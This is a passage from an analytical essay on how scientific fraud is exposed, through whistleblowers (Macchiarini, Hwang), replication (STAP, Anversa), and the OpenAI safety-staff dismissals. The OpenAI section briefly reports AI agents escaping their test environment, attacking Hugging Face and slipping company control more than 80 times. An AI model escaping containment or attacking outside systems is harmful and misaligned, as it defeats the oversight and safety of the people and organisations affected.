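A Spanish case bears more directly on the problem of proof. A woman won a claim for pay discrimination, and her employer then dismissed her for disclosing personal data during the proceedings. The Spanish courts accepted the breach of confidentiality as a valid reason. Rogalska Hedlund (2026) reports in *Europadomstolens domar* that the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in December 2025, because the Spanish courts had paid too little attention to signs that the dismissal was a reprisal.

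Judges assessing a disclosure ask whether the employee had another channel that would have worked, whether the information was authentic and whether the employee acted in good faith. They also weigh the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer, and consider how severe the penalty was. These are sensible questions, but the answers can take years, and the employee has to decide whether to disclose before getting them.

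### Four doctors and 500 pages

The four doctors who reported Macchiarini were Grinnemo, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux and Oscar Simonson. Grinnemo had watched the first operation at Macchiarini's invitation and closed the wound after ten hours of surgery. Two months later he agreed to write a short account of the patient's first month for a paper. According to the essay, he took it from the medical records, which described a patient with an infection in one lung who was otherwise doing well. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected the paper because its follow-up was too short and it lacked data on how the implant had integrated. Macchiarini then sent it to *The Lancet*.

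All four helped care for the Turkish woman who received a plastic windpipe in 2012. In autumn 2013 the first patient came back to the hospital with similar complications, and the doctors began to suspect the implants. Neither patient could speak for themselves, so the doctors asked relatives for permission to read the records, and got it weeks later. Corbascio also applied for ethical permission because, he later told Carl Elliott, a medical ethicist at the University of Minnesota, "I knew that they were going to try to fire us." The doctors compared the records with the published articles in a report of about 500 pages, which did not identify the patients.

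The doctors took their concerns to the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, on 7 March 2014. Grinnemo remembers the meeting as hostile and says he more or less forced the managers to agree to an investigation. Over the following weeks the doctors wrote to Hamsten four times. He replied that they should talk to their supervisors or write a formal complaint. The supervisors had already made clear that they did not want to be involved, and Ulf Lockowandt, who headed the cardiothoracic clinic, took no action. According to the institute, the doctors filed formal complaints in June, August and September 2014 (Karolinska Institutet, 2015).

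On 24 November 2014 *The New York Times* published the main allegations from a leaked copy of the doctors' report. The next day the institute asked Bengt Gerdin to investigate. Officials suspected that one or more of the doctors had leaked the report. Elliott (2024) describes what followed in *How the Karolinska protected Paolo Macchiarini*, an extract from his book on medical whistleblowers. Simonson told Elliott that managers accused the doctors of violating patient privacy and said they would lose their jobs at once. By December the threat had become a formal warning, the last step before dismissal, and Lockowandt was to deliver it.

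The doctors asked for a meeting with the lawyers and brought a union representative, who pointed out that Swedish doctors must consult a patient's records when the patient's life is in danger, so leaving the files closed could have been a crime. On 19 December Lockowandt told the four that they had come close to dismissal before the hospital's lawyers changed their minds. The institute dropped the last threats of a warning on 19 February 2015.

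Elliott writes that the institute also reported the doctors to the police. According to the essay, Johan Bratt, the chief medical officer of the separate Karolinska University Hospital, made the report because the institute forced him to. The doctors were accused of breaking the law by going through patients' charts and of revealing the patients' identities. Corbascio described being questioned in a windowless room with a tape recorder running. The police concluded that the doctors had done nothing wrong.

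A hospital has a duty to ask questions when it learns that four of its doctors have compiled 500 pages from patients' files, because patients need to know that staff will not browse their records or give them to reporters. But the hospital could have settled the matter by asking for the relatives' consents and the ethics application. It had known about the doctors' concerns for months, and it warned the doctors only after the newspaper article appeared.

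Other penalties were less open and harder to prove. Karolinska University Hospital withdrew Simonson's residency offer without giving a reason. Grinnemo did not get a promotion he expected, and he was given fewer operations, often the unpopular ones late in the day. The doctors estimated that they spent 10,000 hours on the investigation, the appeals and their own defence, an average of 2,500 hours each, or well over a year of full-time work. These details come mostly from the doctors. Most of the institute's officials declined to be interviewed for the essay, and the one who answered, Karin Dahlman-Wright, said she knew almost nothing about the doctors' account.

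Macchiarini's complaint about the grant application also did lasting damage. The Swedish Research Council found that Grinnemo had not stolen any data. The institute investigated anyway, and in 2015 its ethics council cleared him of misconduct but found him careless. Karolinska Institutet overturned that decision in March 2017, when Dahlman-Wright was acting vice-chancellor (Karolinska Institutet, 2017). By autumn 2018, according to the essay, Grinnemo had received no research grants since the investigation. The 2017 decision could not make up for three years of missed applications, and funding panels may remember the accusation better than the correction.

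In August 2015 the institute called a press conference to announce that Hamsten had cleared Macchiarini. The doctors asked to attend, but the institute refused. Simonson says officials then phoned his boss to say they were hiring guards to keep the doctors out. Hamsten appeared with members of the Nobel Committee and declared his confidence in Macchiarini. Around the same time, the institute demanded the doctors' correspondence with Gerdin because it suspected they had manipulated him. Its IT department then asked for all their emails from the past year, saying only that "an anonymous person" had requested them.

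The institute's ban on the doctors affected the public record, though it may seem petty compared with a police interrogation. The journalists heard that new documents had cleared the surgeon, and the four people in the country best able to say what the patients' files contained were not there to respond.

### The verdict on the whistleblowers

After the January 2016 television documentary, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International gave the doctors an award. Grinnemo and Simonson moved to Uppsala University. In October 2017, the national expert group gave its opinion on the six windpipe papers. For Better Science (2017) interpreted the opinion as largely clearing the whistleblowers of guilt as co-authors and as criticising the institute for pursuing them while it protected Macchiarini.

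The institute reached a harsher conclusion in June 2018. It held Grinnemo and six other researchers responsible for misconduct, and it called 31 authors blameworthy, including two of the other whistleblowers.

The institute judged all of them as authors. Grinnemo was a co-author of the 2011 paper. The institute's analysis of the papers had found inaccuracies, misleading information, fabricated data, unjustified treatments and missing ethical approvals, according to Offord's *Seven Researchers Guilty of Misconduct in Macchiarini Case*. The institute's president, Ole Petter Ottersen, said the decision followed careful investigations in a case that had shaken public confidence in medical research.

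The principle is sound, because if reporting misconduct cleared an author of responsibility, a guilty co-author could escape blame by accusing the others first. But the institute put Grinnemo, who had helped uncover the false papers, in the same category as the man who led them. According to the essay, Grinnemo had long ago withdrawn his name from the article and had spent years asking for its retraction. He had also written his part from the records he had, after the patient had returned to Iceland.

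Co-authors are often the only insiders who can see that a paper does not match its data. A verdict like this one gives them a strong reason to stay silent, because they are unlikely to be exposed if they do, while reporting leads straight to an investigation of their own part. Simonson told *Science* that the verdict sent the message that "whistleblowers in research will be punished". The institute could have kept the principle without discouraging reports if it had stated what each author got wrong and treated a prompt report as a strong mitigating fact.

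According to the essay, the doctors had no chance to answer the new accusations before the institute published its decision. Swedish law did not allow an appeal, so the courts rejected their attempts to bring one. In July 2021 Grinnemo and three other doctors applied to the European Court of Human Rights (*Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Others against Sweden*, 2023). Three of them had exposed Macchiarini, and the fourth had exposed a different scandal. In September 2023 the court asked the Swedish government to respond.

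Centrum för rättvisa's *The Applicants' Reply to the Government's Observations on the Admissibility and Merits* (2024) argues that the institute acted "both as prosecutor and judge in its own case" and used the misconduct finding to retaliate. The Swedish Medical Association (2024) supported the applicants. It said other staff would take the decision as a warning, which would endanger patients, and it stressed the right to an independent review. There appears to be no ruling yet.

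The institute had a clear conflict of interest, whether or not it meant to retaliate, because its leaders had ignored the doctors in 2014 and cleared Macchiarini in 2015. The management had changed by 2018, but a finding that the whistleblowers shared the blame still made the institute look less at fault for those failures. An outside body might have reached the same verdict on Grinnemo, but people would have had more reason to accept it.

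The courts have since supported the doctors on the main point. In 2023, the Svea Court of Appeal convicted Macchiarini and agreed with the lower court that the operations were not in accordance with science and proven experience. The 2018 decision on Grinnemo remained in place.

### The tip to *PD Notebook*

Ryu Young-joon, the former member of Hwang's team, was working as a hospital doctor when he wrote to the television programme *PD Notebook* in June 2005, shortly after the second paper appeared. He did not report to the university. Hwang was a national hero with strong government support, and Seoul National University had strong reasons to believe in him. An internal complaint from a junior doctor would probably have gone to someone who admired Hwang.

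Reporting to the broadcaster MBC also got Ryu the proof he lacked. He knew how the laboratory worked and which claims to doubt, but he could not show that the eleven cell lines were false. MBC had the cells tested. The doctors in Stockholm had to assemble the proof themselves from files their employer controlled.

Hwang's supporters turned on the people who had exposed him, and Ryu lost his hospital post. He and his wife went into hiding with their baby for about six months, he told *Nature* years later. He eventually rebuilt a career as a pathologist.

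Interviewees' complaints that MBC's reporters had threatened them and lied to get their cooperation damaged the reporters' case for a time. MBC apologised, which The Scientist took as a sign that the complaints were probably true. Its columnist, Tabitha Powledge, was glad that journalists had caught Hwang but did not think science could rely on them. Television crews will spend months investigating a celebrity who claims to have cloned human embryos but not an unknown researcher who adjusts some figures, and most inflated claims are closer to the second kind. A whistleblower whose case wouldn't interest journalists therefore needs an official who is required to read the complaint.

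### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff at AI companies face the same problem of proof, because the evidence about an unreleased model sits on the company's own computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If the allegations are true, even a state with subpoena powers got little evidence, so the people who work with the logs are an important source.

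On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it included independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they should not. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no statute backed them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

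Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

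OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company has not published the specific violations.

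The three gave their own account in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answer the allegations they know of:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter replies that close contact with METR was part of his task, and that the company was still making up the rules for such an investigation as it went along.
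- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

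They also deny being the source of an article in *The Information* about a new type of model that might be harder to monitor, and say the article harmed their work. They had heard rumours about a shared memo to the board, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has the emails and access logs. The letter is more specific, so the company could refute parts of it if they were false. That counts slightly in the researchers' favour, though they have an obvious interest in telling the story this way. An employer can have good reasons not to publish a personnel file. OpenAI also needs secrecy about models that can break into other companies' computers, since a careless email about a weakness could help an attacker.

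In a *Fortune* commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. The three have worked inside a frontier AI lab and help AI whistleblowers, so they know the pressures well but are also advocates. Their charge depends on Korbak's and Balesni's accounts of what managers told them. Balesni says he lost the company's trust for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI's published statements neither confirm nor specifically deny that.

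It is also unclear whether the three OpenAI researchers were whistleblowers when they lost their jobs. None of them says they had reported wrongdoing. By their own account they were doing authorised work with outsiders, and the dispute is about how much they were allowed to share. The Karolinska doctors, by contrast, had accused a named man of specific falsehoods. The police had cleared the doctors of breaking the law, whereas no independent body has examined the researchers' conduct.

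In both episodes, an employer under outside scrutiny accused insiders of misusing the confidential information that an examiner would need. According to the letter, if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Whoever is right about the three, colleagues who cannot see the evidence will guess cautiously and tell METR less.

### What protects AI staff

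Until recently, US law gave AI whistleblowers very little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law generally protects private employees only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Contracts have also discouraged staff from speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

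California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for large AI developers. It protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers reports that the act has been breached, including its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

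If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and inform directors every quarter.

The proposed federal law is broader. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have been protected under that standard for decades, and judges have not required the danger to be catastrophic. Staff would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. The bill covers reports inside and outside the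 company, and bars contracts that commit staff to private arbitration before a dispute arises. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version was law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to close the remaining gaps.

### Would these rules have protected the Karolinska doctors?

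SB 53 would not have protected the doctors who reported Macchiarini, even if it had covered hospitals and its terms had meant the same there. Their job was to treat patients, and nobody had made them responsible for assessing the risks of his research. The harm was also too small, because the known deaths after synthetic windpipes were far fewer than 50 and followed separate operations over several years. Even the planned international trial of up to 100 patients would probably not have counted, because each operation would have been a separate incident. An engineer at an AI company who happens to find a dangerous fault while doing other work could also be unprotected, because assessing such risks is not part of their job.

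The part of the act on false statements comes closer to what the doctors reported, which was that published papers misdescribed the patients. But it applies to statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. The act protects an employee in California who knows that such a statement is false, but it probably doesn't protect one who knows that the company published only its best test score, even if many investors relied on that score.

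The federal bill would have protected the doctors much better. The danger to the windpipe patients was specific and substantial, the doctors had the records to support a reasonable belief that it existed, and it would not have mattered that they had no duty to look into the research. The warning of December 2014 and the withdrawn residency are typical of the reprisals such laws are meant to stop, although the doctors would still have had to link the withdrawal to their report. The bill's coverage of contractors might also have helped, because the institute and the hospital both had power over the doctors and each could have said the other was responsible for the reprisals.

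Their complaint about artificial gullets in rats would have been harder to protect because it concerned false data in an animal study, which endangers patients only indirectly. Ryu's tip would have had the same weakness. It also went to a broadcaster, while the California act and the federal bill mainly protect reports to employers and officials.

Neither law would clearly have prevented the 2018 decision. It came four years after the complaint, and the institute could have answered that it had judged 43 authors and found against 38. A court might well accept this as a legitimate and independent reason, unless the doctors could show that the institute had treated them more harshly than other co-authors who had done as little. Laws against retaliation protect whistleblowers better from sudden dismissal than from a real inquiry into a real fault they share.

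Internal channels failed the doctors almost completely. They went to the vice-chancellor, who wanted to keep Macchiarini, and he sent them back to supervisors who depended on him. An anonymous channel like the one SB 53 requires would not have hidden them for long, since very few people had treated both patients. Korbak was in a similar position as METR's technical contact. The law's monthly updates might have helped more, because they would have required a written explanation of why the August complaint was still waiting in January. Quarterly reports to directors would have put the allegations before the institute's board in 2014, more than a year before the documentary did, although a board equally keen on Macchiarini could still have ignored them.

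None of these protections covers the kind of contact that Korbak says he lost his job over. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so telling its staff about a problem is not a protected report under SB 53, even when the company has invited them in. A contract between the company and the evaluator could protect such contact by listing what employees may share and forbidding retaliation against them for answering the evaluator's questions. The letter asks OpenAI for something close to the first of these terms, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

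## Replication by other laboratories

Scientists in other laboratories can check a claim by replicating the study, which means independently repeating its procedure to see whether the result recurs. Unlike whistleblowing, replication doesn't require access to the first laboratory's records, and nobody there has to risk a job. But a failed replication shows only that the result did not recur, not whether the first team cheated, made a mistake or knew something that the second team didn't.

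Reanalysis means re-examining the original data or materials, such as cells, images or DNA sequences. It can show how a false result came about, as it did when MBC had Hwang's cell lines tested, but only if someone hands over the materials.

Doctors who track treated patients for years may find that a treatment stopped working or never worked. This long-term follow-up is a weak check if the original team does it. For example, Macchiarini's group published a five-year follow-up of the Barcelona patient that contained falsified figures.

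### How quickly STAP fell

*Nature* published the two STAP papers on 29 January 2014. The method sounded easy. Researchers bathed spleen cells from newborn mice in weak acid for 25 minutes, then kept them in a dish for a week. Laboratories around the world tried it, and within days readers were posting complaints about the papers' images on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, according to Bioscience Technology's *New Stem Cell Sagas* (2014).

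Paul Knoepfler opened a page on his blog, *STAP NEW DATA* (2014), where anyone could post replication results. The earliest report dates from 10 February, and by 24 March there were eleven. None was a clear success. One group saw a promising green signal, which turned out to be autofluorescence, the natural glow of stressed or dying cells. Another group tested rat spleen cells and detected a protein typical of pluripotent cells.

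These were poor replications because most people used other cells, such as connective-tissue cells from mouse embryos or human skin. One commenter objected that a fair test needed cells from mice less than a week old. Another replied that most scientists wanted to know whether the method would work on the cells they cared about. Both had a point, but a failure with human skin cells is weak evidence against Obokata's mouse result. Knoepfler also warned that the page might attract reports of failure, since anyone who succeeded would probably save the result for a journal.

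On 5 March, Obokata, Yoshiki Sasai and Hitoshi Niwa released detailed tips on the method. Knoepfler responded that it might be "something one can only rarely get to work", as quoted in Science News' *Acid-bath method for making stem cells under fire* (2014), whereas the papers had described a simple technique.

Kenneth Lee's team in Hong Kong ran a more careful test. *Open study hopes to put STAP in the past* (Amsen, 2014) describes how Lee had been posting his attempts online as he made them. In May his team published a failed replication that followed the new tips, *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent* (Tang, Lo and colleagues, 2014). They used spleen cells from five-day-old mice with a gene that makes pluripotent cells glow green, and first confirmed that the gene worked by checking that the mice's immature sperm cells glowed. Because adding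 the cells weakened the acid slightly, they started with stronger acid to reach the recommended level. The treated spleen cells did not switch on the green gene or three natural genes typical of pluripotency. A few clumps glowed, but a dye showed that those cells were dead.

The largest test appeared in *Nature* in September 2015. According to The Japan Times' *Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced* (2015), seven laboratories in the United States, China, the Netherlands and Israel made 133 attempts to reproduce the cells, and all failed. One of the laboratories was at Harvard Medical School, where the senior co-author Charles Vacanti worked. George Daley of Harvard, who led the study, acknowledged that nobody can prove a negative, but he told BioNews that the results were "neither robust nor reproducible" in laboratories that should have been expert enough to get them.

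The replications could not explain where the original mice had come from. Obokata's team had published pictures of embryos that did contain pluripotent cells, and reanalysis showed what those cells were. In March 2014, genetic tests suggested that some STAP lines came from the wrong strains of mice, according to Akst's *STAP Confusion Abounds*. That December, RIKEN's investigators matched three supposed STAP lines to three existing embryonic stem-cell lines. In September 2015, a team that included RIKEN scientists reported in a second *Nature* paper that it had sequenced the whole genomes of the surviving materials and found that all the materials came from established embryonic stem-cell lines.

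*Mystery Lingers Over STAP "Acid Bath" Stem Cells* (Fox, 2015) reports that the investigators also found two more fabricated figures. Obokata had drawn a growth curve without counting the cells. She had also selected data for a figure on methylation, the chemical marks that help to switch genes off and that pluripotent cells lack on certain genes. RIKEN's sequencing facility had kept the original results. According to a commenter on Knoepfler's blog who explained the investigators' slides, three of the 96 samples had very few marks, but the published figure showed 18 such samples. Replication could not have revealed this selection, because the fault was in the record of one experiment.

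Some reanalysis needed only public data. Endo, in *Quality control method for RNA-seq using single nucleotide polymorphism allele frequency*, used the STAP papers' genetic data to show how small inherited differences can reveal which cells are in a sample. Endo worked at RIKEN, but anyone with the skill could have done the same.

Even so, the investigators could not say who had put the embryonic cells there. Knoepfler's *Perspectives on final RIKEN report on STAP cell scandal* (2014) reports that they thought three accidental contaminations by different lines were unlikely, and suspected that someone had done it deliberately. Lee also pointed out that embryonic stem cells did not fully explain the green placentas in the published pictures, because they contribute very little to the placenta. Somebody may have mixed in a second kind of cell.

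Knoepfler thought that without social media the papers would probably have stayed unretracted through 2015. He may be right, though the failed replications alone probably wouldn't have forced a retraction so soon. RIKEN's first finding of misconduct, in April 2014, concerned images. The failed replications, however, made it very hard to argue that the problems with the images were careless mistakes in the record of a real discovery.

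### Fourteen years after the first failures

Other laboratories also failed to replicate Anversa's result, but he kept his reputation for much longer. By 2004 three groups had reported that bone marrow cells did not become heart muscle in mice. *Changing Metabolism in Differentiating Cardiac Progenitor Cells* summarises later evidence that the transplanted cells that stayed in the heart became mature blood cells instead.

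By then Anversa's group had made a different claim, reporting in 2003 that the heart contains its own stem cells, marked by the same surface protein, c-kit. According to *Cell Therapy in the Treatment of Coronary Heart Disease*, the group reported that transplanting these cells into rats restored up to 70% of the damaged muscle. The failed replications of 2004 tested bone marrow cells, so a supporter could accept those failures and still believe in the heart's own stem cells.

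Independent groups then also failed to turn the new cells into heart muscle. But in most animal experiments the treated hearts pumped somewhat better, even though nobody could show that the cells had become muscle. Researchers could therefore report an encouraging result or a failure, depending on whether they measured pumping or looked for new muscle. The idea survived partly because its supporters could count better pumping, a weaker result, as a success.

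Charles Murry, whose laboratory had reported one of the failed replications in 2004, wrote to Harvard in 2009, when the medical school was considering Anversa for a professorship. He warned in the letter, which Reuters saw, that Harvard would "lend its good name to this controversial work" and to the clinical trials that came out of it. Jeffrey Flier, then the dean, said he and the hiring committee heard from more admirers than critics. He recommended the appointment but asked the hospital's leaders to watch Anversa's work closely, and they told him there were no problems.

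Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital did not request the 31 retractions until October 2018, almost six years after the insiders' report, Taylor reported at the time in *Dozens of Retractions Requested for Heart Stem Cell Studies*. By then the hospital had paid to settle a federal case over the grants. *Nature* told Reuters that the two institutions had never contacted it about the 2001 paper that started this line of research.

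Meanwhile the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, kept funding research on whether adult stem cells can regenerate or heal the heart. Reuters counted at least $588 million since 2001. About 43% of it, more than $249 million, came after March 2013, when the government already knew of the allegations. If the count runs to the end of 2021, as Reuters' figures for individual researchers do, the agency spent about $28 million a year both before and after that date.

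The NIH told Reuters that its decisions were "supported by a substantial body of evidence" from animal studies. Steven Houser, a former president of the American Heart Association, argued that scientists needed the research to test the idea, and that the idea "went away because of careful science" rather than because of the fraud. Joshua Hare of the University of Miami, who had edited one of Anversa's retracted papers, said that nobody had yet run a big enough study.

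Part of this defence is sound. The total covers a whole field, most of which had no connection with fabrication, and it may include grants that helped to disprove the idea. A funder that stopped at every unproven accusation would also harm innocent people. But the animal evidence was mixed on the central question of whether the cells made muscle, and some of the most impressive results came from the laboratory under investigation. The agency could have asked for independent replication of the main animal results before paying for more trials. Jeffery Molkentin of Cincinnati Children's Hospital asked why such studies persisted once scientists knew the earlier work was false.

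Patients joined trials without knowing any of this. *The Lancet* attached a warning to the SCIPIO trial's paper in 2014, but about 125 patients in the follow-up trial, CONCERT-HF, heard of the problems only in December 2018. One patient had died in 2016 when the heart was perforated during preparations for the trial. *Cardiac regeneration following myocardial infarction* reports that the trial found no significant difference from placebo in the heart's pumping, its volume or the size of the scar. A combined count of serious heart problems did differ between the groups, though no single kind of problem did. This test of the treatment in people came nearly two decades after Anversa's first claim.

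### When each attempt is an operation

Nobody could responsibly test Macchiarini's windpipes by repeating the experiment, as Lee did with STAP. A second surgeon would have had to replace part of a patient's airway with a graft that might collapse. Pierre Delaere, who argued from Leuven that the method couldn't work, was not going to operate on patients to prove it.

Macchiarini repeated the operation many times and in several countries, but a surgeon repeating his own work is not independent replication. The failures were also hard to interpret. His patients had cancer or severe injuries, so he could blame a death on the patient's condition, and there was no comparison group to show how similar patients fared without a graft. Seven of the nine people with synthetic windpipes had died by 2016. A similar failure rate in laboratory dishes would have given an early warning without harming patients.

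The key evidence was in medical records. The four Stockholm doctors reanalyzed the patients' files, which they could do only because they worked at the hospital. In Barcelona, the hospital publicly reported that the graft had failed eleven years after the operation.

Replication could still have helped at an earlier stage. Asplund found that nobody had tried Macchiarini's combination of materials in whole animals. If there had been an animal study, other laboratories could have repeated it without endangering anyone, and a bad result would have come before the first patient was treated. Once surgeons began operating on people, the only remaining checks were controlled trials, which the windpipes never had, and follow-up by doctors with no stake in the method.

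### Why the speeds differed

| | STAP | Anversa | Macchiarini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one attempt took | About a week of cell culture | Heart surgery on mice, later specially bred mice | An operation on a patient |
| Instructions | Incomplete; more detail after five weeks | Published, but scientists disagreed about how to identify the cells | Surgery described in journals, with a false account of the outcome |
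| Who held the original evidence | RIKEN, a co-author's laboratory and public databases | Mostly Anversa's own laboratory | The hospitals |
| Power over the field | Little outside RIKEN | Seats on grant panels and allies who edited journals | Strong support from his employers |
| First failure reported by outsiders | 12 days | 3 years | No replication possible |
| Finding of misconduct by the employer | 2 months | 17 years | 6½ years for the plastic windpipes |

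The first failed replications came much sooner for STAP than for Anversa's work because STAP was easier to test. Trying it took a week and some mouse spleens, and offered a chance to join the biggest story in the field. Anversa's experiment required surgery on a mouse's heart and then a difficult judgement about which cells were new muscle. Ease of replication will also matter for AI, where outsiders can rerun a company's published test fairly easily once they have the model.

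Murry and others had already done the experiments by 2004, so their cost can't explain the fourteen-year delay that followed. The obstacle was that people other than the critics controlled the evidence and much of the field. Anversa's laboratory kept nearly everything apart from Buchholz's carbon measurements. In the STAP case, by contrast, a co-author who had begun to doubt the work held some of the cells, and the sequencing facility had its own copy of the data. Samples had also left Hwang's control, so nobody needed to repeat his cloning, which would have required scarce human eggs.

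A published protocol helped less than one might expect. The STAP papers left out so much detail that early failures were easy to dismiss, and the tips the authors issued on 5 March made the method look less simple. But a protocol defines what counts as a fair attempt, and without one the authors could have dismissed every failure by saying the other laboratory had run the wrong experiment.

Anversa also had influence over the people who would fund or publish his critics. According to Reuters, he, his collaborator Roberto Bolli and Mark Sussman of San Diego State University received about $139 million between 2001 and 2021 as sole lead researchers, more than a third of what went to the field's top 20. Bolli sat on six NIH panels that funded heart stem-cell research, and Sussman sat on eight. Bolli also edited *Circulation Research* from 2009 to 2019. Another collaborator, Joseph Loscalzo,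 edited *Circulation* from 2004 to 2016 while heading the department of medicine at the Brigham. The two journals together published more than 300 pieces that cited Anversa's work, and later retracted 14 of the 56 articles from his laboratory.

None of this proves that anyone suppressed a critic. The NIH bars panel members from judging their own grants or their collaborators', and a small field will always have to draw its referees from people who know each other. At least one sceptic, Robb MacLellan of the University of Washington, served on a grant panel alongside Anversa. But the conflict rule covers only individual grants, so it doesn't prevent a panel from being made up of people who have all built careers on the same hypothesis and would naturally find another study of it more promising than one designed to refute it.

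### The objection that the critics lacked skill

Defenders of both STAP and Anversa answered failed replications by saying other scientists had done the experiment badly. Obokata said she had made STAP cells more than 200 times. In September 2014, Vacanti and his colleague Koji Kojima released a revised protocol, conceding that the cells were hard to make but promising better results, according to Science News (2014).

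Replications sometimes fail because cell culture depends on details that scientists forget to write down, such as how often to change the liquid. The STAP papers omitted something much larger. They described a bath of hydrochloric acid, but Obokata's team had most often used ATP, a molecule found in all cells that is acidic in solution. A laboratory that followed the papers exactly was therefore not using Obokata's usual method. *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* cites the team's patent application as the source for the use of ATP.

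Niwa, a co-author who had the other authors' private advice, was well placed to test whether such details explained the failures. In *Investigation of the cellular reprogramming phenomenon* (2016), he found that ATP did produce many more clumps of liver cells than hydrochloric acid, and that some clumps contained a few cells with a protein typical of pluripotency. There were at most 24 such cells for every million he started with, and he couldn't tell whether the treatment had created them or they had been there all along. He put pieces of the clumps into 244 mouse embryos, and none of the 117 that developed contained cells descended from the clumps. None of the clumps grew into a lasting cell line.

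RIKEN also let Obokata try the experiment herself, in new rooms with fresh materials. She prepared the clumps, and colleagues who routinely made such embryos did the injections. They injected 1,051 embryos and recovered 591, but her cells had not contributed significantly to any of them. The original paper had reported 64 successes from 264 injected embryos, or 24%, a rate that would have given about 250 successes from 1,051.

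Haruko Obokata's failure to reproduce her STAP results is strong evidence against the published claim, but weaker evidence against a much rarer effect. If one embryo in a thousand had worked, there would still have been about a 35% chance of seeing none in 1,051. Shinichi Aizawa, who supervised the attempt, also noted that she got about a tenth as many green clumps as the papers reported, that time was short and the press hostile, and that Teruhiko Wakayama, who had done the original injections, gave no advice. The STAP papers were exciting because the method was supposed to be quick and efficient. Defenders can always propose an effect too rare or delicate for anyone to have seen, but doing so gives up that claim.

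The number of failed attempts is limited evidence because the failures may share a cause. If each of the 133 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all would fail would be less than one in a million. But if every laboratory lacked the same unwritten trick, all 133 would fail, and together they would be little better evidence than one failure. Niwa's private advice, Obokata's own attempt and the genetic tests are therefore stronger evidence than the number of failures. The genetic tests are especially useful because they explain the original success without assuming anything about the skill of the people who failed.

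Scientists who defer to a colleague's skill can also miss errors they are best placed to find. Wakayama once bred a mouse grown from STAP cells and got offspring without the green gene, which should have been impossible. A commenter on Knoepfler's blog who had read RIKEN's final report wrote that Wakayama assumed he had made a mistake, because he doubts himself first when helping with someone else's project. The team therefore missed a chance to discover that the cells were not what Obokata said.

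Anversa's defenders have made a more technical argument about lineage tracing, the method critics used to test the heart's c-kit cells. The critics bred mice in which cells that use the c-kit gene, and all their descendants, carry a permanent coloured label. Very few heart muscle cells had the label. *Targeting Cardiac Stem Cell Senescence to Treat Cardiac Aging and Disease* argues that the label reaches fewer than 10% of the true stem cells, and that inserting it disables one copy of the c-kit gene, which makes the cells worse at forming muscle.

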